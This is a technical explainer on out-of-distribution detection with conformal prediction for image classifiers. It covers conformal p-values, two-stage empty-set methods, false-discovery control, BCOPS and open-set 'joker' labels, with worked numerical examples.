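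A better density estimate can make detection of unfamiliar images worse. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian cluster per ImageNet class to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with an identity matrix. Detection steadily improved as the fit to familiar images got worse. They explain this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar points have a mean of 0, unfamiliar points have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring points by the true density of the familiar points flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left flags the points furthest to the right and reaches 92%. If the unfamiliar points had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 8%.

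*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some extreme training images lie further from the other familiar images than near-OOD images do. A threshold that accepts 99% of a class's own members has to include most of these extremes, so it also lets in unfamiliar images that lie closer. Having more classes also gives an unfamiliar image more chances to be accepted. If each of 1,000 classes independently had a 0.1% chance of accepting a sprite, the sprite would have a 63% chance of getting at least one label.

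Features from an earlier layer might help, since they keep more of the information that the last layers discard. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) builds its detector on such features for this reason. For sprites, these features could easily make the score worse. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so the score would probably rate the beagle sprite as just as unfamiliar as the invented creature.

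On medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at predicting which images the classifier would get wrong. A distance score can miss such an error when a familiar image's features lie well inside the wrong class.

### Coverage can't choose the score

The coverage guarantee is no basis for choosing between these scores. Suppose any density score is changed only for pixel art, so that every sprite passes the threshold for every class. If no pixel art occurs among the familiar photographs, the calibration scores, thresholds and coverage stay exactly the same. They also stay the same if the change makes every sprite fail every threshold. The invented creature would get all 1,000 labels under the first version and none under the second, but a user could not tell which version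 they had from any number of familiar photographs.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) proposes a separate measure for comparing scores. For detecting novelty, the relevant measure is the share of unfamiliar images that get empty sets, compared with the share of familiar images that do at the same α.

That comparison seems to be missing for current networks. *DANCE* (2026) builds label sets from an image's neighbourhood in the embeddings of a pretrained model such as CLIP, and focuses on the size and robustness of the sets. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) comes closer. It reports how often its sets include the images they should and how often they exclude the others, and it uses CIFAR-10 and house numbers as unfamiliar data. But its sets are regions of feature space learned without class labels, so an image outside one is rejected by a single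 test, not given an empty set of labels. Apparently no one has published a count of empty sets for sprites with any of these scores.

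## Testing for outliers before forming the prediction set

A density or distance score has to recognise unfamiliar images and also choose among the known labels, and it may be good at only one of these. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, gave small sets on CIFAR-10 but was poor at detecting unfamiliar images. A two-stage method uses a separate score for each job:

1. Compute an outlier score a(x), one number for the whole image, which is high when the image looks unfamiliar. If it is too high, return the empty set and stop.
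2. Otherwise, form a conformal prediction set with any of the usual scores, and always include the label that fits best.

The second stage always returns at least one label, so only the first can produce an empty set. An empty set therefore means that the image looked more unusual than almost all the calibration photographs, whereas an empty LAC set may just mean that several labels fit equally well.

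### The conformal p-value

The first stage needs a threshold for "too high". Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, take it from n calibration images that played no part in building the score. These images need no labels. The conformal p-value of a new image x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with a(x_i) ≥ a(x)) / (n + 1)

and the first stage returns the empty set when p(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the share of false alarms that the user tolerates.

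Suppose there are 99 calibration photographs and the outlier score is the distance to the nearest training image. If two of the photographs score at least as high as the sprite, its p-value is 0.03, and at ε = 0.05 it gets an empty set. If 30 do, its p-value is 0.31 and it goes on to the second stage.

The limit on false alarms follows from the same ranking argument as the coverage guarantee. Without ties, the p-value of a familiar image is equally likely to be 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1) and so on up to 1, which gives

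P(p(X) ≤ ε) = ⌊(n+1)ε⌋ / (n+1) ≤ ε

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they can't cause extra false alarms. (The formula that Novello and colleagues print has the inequality the wrong way round for their scores. Code that copied it would flag the most familiar images.)

A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of familiar images would look at least this unusual. It isn't the probability that the sprite is familiar, which also depends on how common unfamiliar images are.

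### Coverage after both stages

For a familiar photograph with true label Y, the final set can miss Y in two ways. The first stage may wrongly return the empty set, which has probability at most ε, or the second-stage set may not contain Y, which has probability at most α. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of the two, so

P(Y is in the final set) ≥ 1 − α − ε

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, coverage is at least 0.90. This bound holds even if the two kinds of error are dependent, so the same photographs can calibrate both stages. If the photographs that look unusual are also the ones whose sets would have missed the true label, the errors overlap and coverage is closer to 0.95. Among the photographs that pass the first stage, at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the sets miss the true label.

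*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a different guarantee for the same design. It chooses both thresholds jointly to limit the share of familiar images that get an empty set and the share of non-empty sets that miss the true label. The two limits hold together with a probability of at least 90% over draws of the calibration set. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the limits were 5% and 1%, which implies an overall coverage of at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The outlier score was ODIN, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters the image before taking the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second stage used APS scores.

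The method kept to both limits about as often as promised, and it flagged more than 99% of 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the experimenters had shrunk to CIFAR size. This strong result may owe a lot to the choice of test images. Catching 99% of unfamiliar images with a 5% false alarm rate implies an AUROC of at least 94%. When Novello and colleagues ran ODIN on the OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-10, with a different network, its AUROC was only 80.25% on near-OOD images and 87.21% on far-OOD ones. Shrinking a large photograph to 32×32 pixels may also leave traces that make it easier to detect.

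### One calibration set, one false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is limited to ε only on average over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. A user draws one set and keeps its threshold, so the actual rate stays slightly above or below ε for all later images.

Bates and colleagues describe the variation in this rate with a Beta(ℓ, n+1−ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊(n+1)ε⌋. The test flags an image when its score is above the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so the false-alarm rate is the share of all familiar images above that point. Replacing each calibration score with the share of familiar images above it gives n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of these. The Beta distribution applies to any outlier score with a continuous distribution.

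| Calibration images | ε | Distribution of the false-alarm rate | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | Beta(10, 91) | 9.9% | 3.0 points |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | Beta(160, 1441) | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | Beta(16, 1585) | 1.0% | 0.25 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Beta(1000, 9001) | 10.0% | 0.3 points |

With 100 calibration images and ε = 0.1, the false-alarm rate could easily exceed 15%. Smaller values of ε require more images because the relative error depends on nε, where n is the number of calibration images. At ε = 0.01, there is a fair chance that the rate will exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 images.

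Novello and colleagues used SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, to check the last row of the table. They split its extra collection of more than 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 each. For each set, they measured the false-alarm rate at ε = 0.1 on the remaining 520,000 or so images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones.

A user who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can raise the p-values. Bates and colleagues replace the value i/(n+1) with a larger number b_i, chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most t for every threshold t at once. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With higher p-values, the test raises fewer false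 alarms but also misses more unfamiliar images.

Published benchmark scores have the same weakness, since they estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of familiar test images. The ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the false-alarm rate. Novello and colleagues therefore propose a "conformal AUROC", which replaces each estimated false-alarm rate on that curve with an upper limit. With 99% confidence, these limits hold for all thresholds at once. On the OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, this lowered the AUROC by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points for MSP and by 0.9 to 1.5 for the nearest-neighbour distance.

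Papers often claim a record for a new method by a smaller margin than that. But all the methods are tested on the same images and lose similar amounts, so the correction is more useful for judging how far to trust a single score than for deciding which method is better. It also accounts only for chance in the choice of familiar images. A score that does well against textures and house numbers may still do badly against sprites, and this kind of correction can't detect that.

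### No guarantee for the share caught

The false-alarm guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar images pass the first stage. If the outlier score were a random number, the guarantee would still hold, and the test would catch a share of about ε of the sprites. A test can also catch fewer, as happened with the feature-distance score that accepted every plain black, white and grey image on two ConvNeXt networks. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) likewise notes that controlling false alarms often reduces a test's power to detect outliers, and that some unfamiliar images do not look strange enough to flag.

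A test at ε = 0.05 uses the same cut-off as FPR95, so on test sets with a published FPR95, the share of outliers it catches is 100% minus that figure, apart from sampling error.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask whether any algorithm could guarantee good detection after training only on familiar images. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best available rule as the training set grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration.

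Whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar images depends on the rules available to it as well as on the images. Suppose each image is a single number, familiar images lie between 0 and 1, and a rule can flag either everything above a cut-off or everything below one. Flagging everything above 1 works perfectly if the unfamiliar images all lie above 1, but if they all lie below 0, the right rule is to flag everything below 0. The training data are identical in the two cases, so the algorithm must choose the same rule in both, and it fails in at least one. A rule that flags everything outside the interval would work in both cases.

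If familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap, even that rule doesn't help. The best decision about a picture in the overlap depends on how common each kind is there, and familiar training images don't contain that information. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable when the range of possible cases includes such overlaps. They also prove that learnability can fail without any overlap. For fully connected networks, detection over all non-overlapping cases is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this is little reassurance because there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour pictures of 224×224 pixels.

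According to Fang and colleagues, detection is learnable in some narrower cases, including when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both label and style. The invented-creature sprite seems to fit that description. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results highly pessimistic given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is weaker than uniform learnability because it doesn't require one rate of learning for every case. Even a positive result of this kind doesn't establish whether a user has enough photographs to detect sprites.

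### When most alarms are false

In the earlier example with 10,000 uploads, most of the images that the MSP cut-off rejected were familiar photographs. A test that catches more of the novel images can also reject mostly familiar ones. Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 uploads are novel, but the test catches 60% of them at an ε of 5%.

| Images | Empty set | At least one label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
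| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 empty sets, about 11%, are correct alarms. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the other 495 are exactly 5% of the 9,900 familiar images. If half of the uploads were novel, the same test would give 3,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 92% of the empty sets would be correct.

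A user who has the whole batch can directly control the share of false alarms among the empty sets. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m images, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k images with the smallest p-values. The average share of false alarms among the flagged images is at most q. Proofs of this usually require independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share the same calibration images. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works because the p-values tend to rise and fall together. As with ε, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

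The drawback is a much stricter threshold. To flag 60 of the 10,000 images with q = 0.1, the procedure needs 60 p-values of 0.0006 or less, instead of the earlier 0.05. That takes at least 1,666 calibration images, because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n+1). With exactly 1,666, each flagged image has to look more unusual than every calibration photograph, and many of the 60 sprites probably wouldn't look that unusual.

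Other standard methods do fail on dependent p-values. One is Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when the calibration and test sets are large, with three times as many test images as calibration images, the test wrongly flags about 20.5% of outlier-free batches at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. They also give a corrected version.

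### Learning from the unlabelled test images

A batch of uploads contains more information than its p-values, because the novel images are in it, though nobody has marked them. Guan and Tibshirani use this in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), works class by class:

1. Split the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images into two halves each.
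2. For class k, train a binary classifier on the first halves to separate the training images of class k from the test images. Its output estimates v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)), where f_k is the density of class k and f_test is the density of the test batch.
3. For a test image in the second half, include label k unless its output ranks in roughly the lowest α share among the second-half training images of class k.
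4. Swap the halves and repeat.

If the batch contains many sprites, a sprite is common among the test images but rare in every known class, so its v_k is low for every k and its prediction set is empty. As with the density method, coverage is at least 1 − α for each class.

Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two other methods on simulated ten-dimensional data with two known classes. A third of the 1,500 test points were outliers, which differed from both classes in a dimension that doesn't help tell the classes apart. All three methods used α = 0.05.

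| Method | Outliers with an empty set | Familiar points with only the correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% |
| Comparison of the known classes with each other | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

They also trained the methods on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten digits. BCOPS was best at returning empty sets for the new digits 6 to 9, but did slightly worse on the familiar digits than the method that compares the known classes. The density method was the worst on both groups of digits, even though its sets are supposed to be empty far from the training data.

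The unlabelled batch can also be used to estimate the share of novel images caught, which the false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The estimate is the number of empty sets minus the expected number of false alarms, divided by the estimated number of novel images. In the example with 10,000 uploads, this gives (555 − 495)/100, or 60%. On the digits, the estimates matched the true rates reasonably well. But when novel images are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the user estimated that rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, the result in the example would be about 10%.

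Guan and Tibshirani's BCOPS also assumes that each known class looks the same in training and test data, although the mix of classes can change. Sprites could easily violate this assumption. Beagle sprites don't look like beagle photographs, so BCOPS would treat them as outliers along with the invented creatures.

### New classes from the same source

An image can have a new label even when it comes from the same source as the others. For example, a face-recognition system regularly receives portraits of people who aren't in its data, and these look much like the other portraits. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, by Xie, Sesia and colleagues, covers this case. Because the old and new images are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee can extend to new labels.

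Ordinary conformal sets contain only labels seen in the data, so their coverage can't exceed the probability that the next label has already been seen. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, half of all new images have an unseen label, so coverage is at most 50% instead of the intended 90%. The remedy is to add a "joker" symbol that stands for every unseen label, so that a set containing it counts as correct when the label is new.

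The method includes the joker unless a test rules out a new label. The simplest p-value for this test uses only the labels:

p = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

where M₁ is the number of labels that appear exactly once among the n labelled images. If the next image has a new label, it becomes one of M₁ + 1 images whose label appears once among all n + 1. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to come last, so the chance that one of those did is (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 portraits and 199 people who appear once, p is about 0.2 and the joker stays in. With nine such people, p is about 0.01, and the method can usually leave the joker out. A better version also uses the images, by comparing the new portrait with those of people who appear once.

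A second test can remove all the known labels and leave only the joker. The user divides the tolerated error α among the two tests and the ordinary conformal set, and coverage is at least 1 − α by the same addition of error probabilities as in the two-stage method. (The experiments chose the division from the data, which the proof doesn't strictly allow.)

In tests on CelebA portraits of 2,000 people, the method reached its 80% coverage target with anywhere from 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short when there were few labelled images, because many test portraits then showed people who weren't in the labelled data.

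This wouldn't help with the invented creature. Every ImageNet class has hundreds of photographs, so M₁ is 0 and the p-value is as small as possible whatever the new image shows. The method would therefore normally leave out the joker and return ordinary labels for the sprite. The joker accounts for new labels that appear at the rate estimated from the data, but the sprite comes from a different source. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* suggests combining the two approaches in future work, so that a face-recognition system could return the joker for a stranger and decline to answer for a picture that isn't a face.
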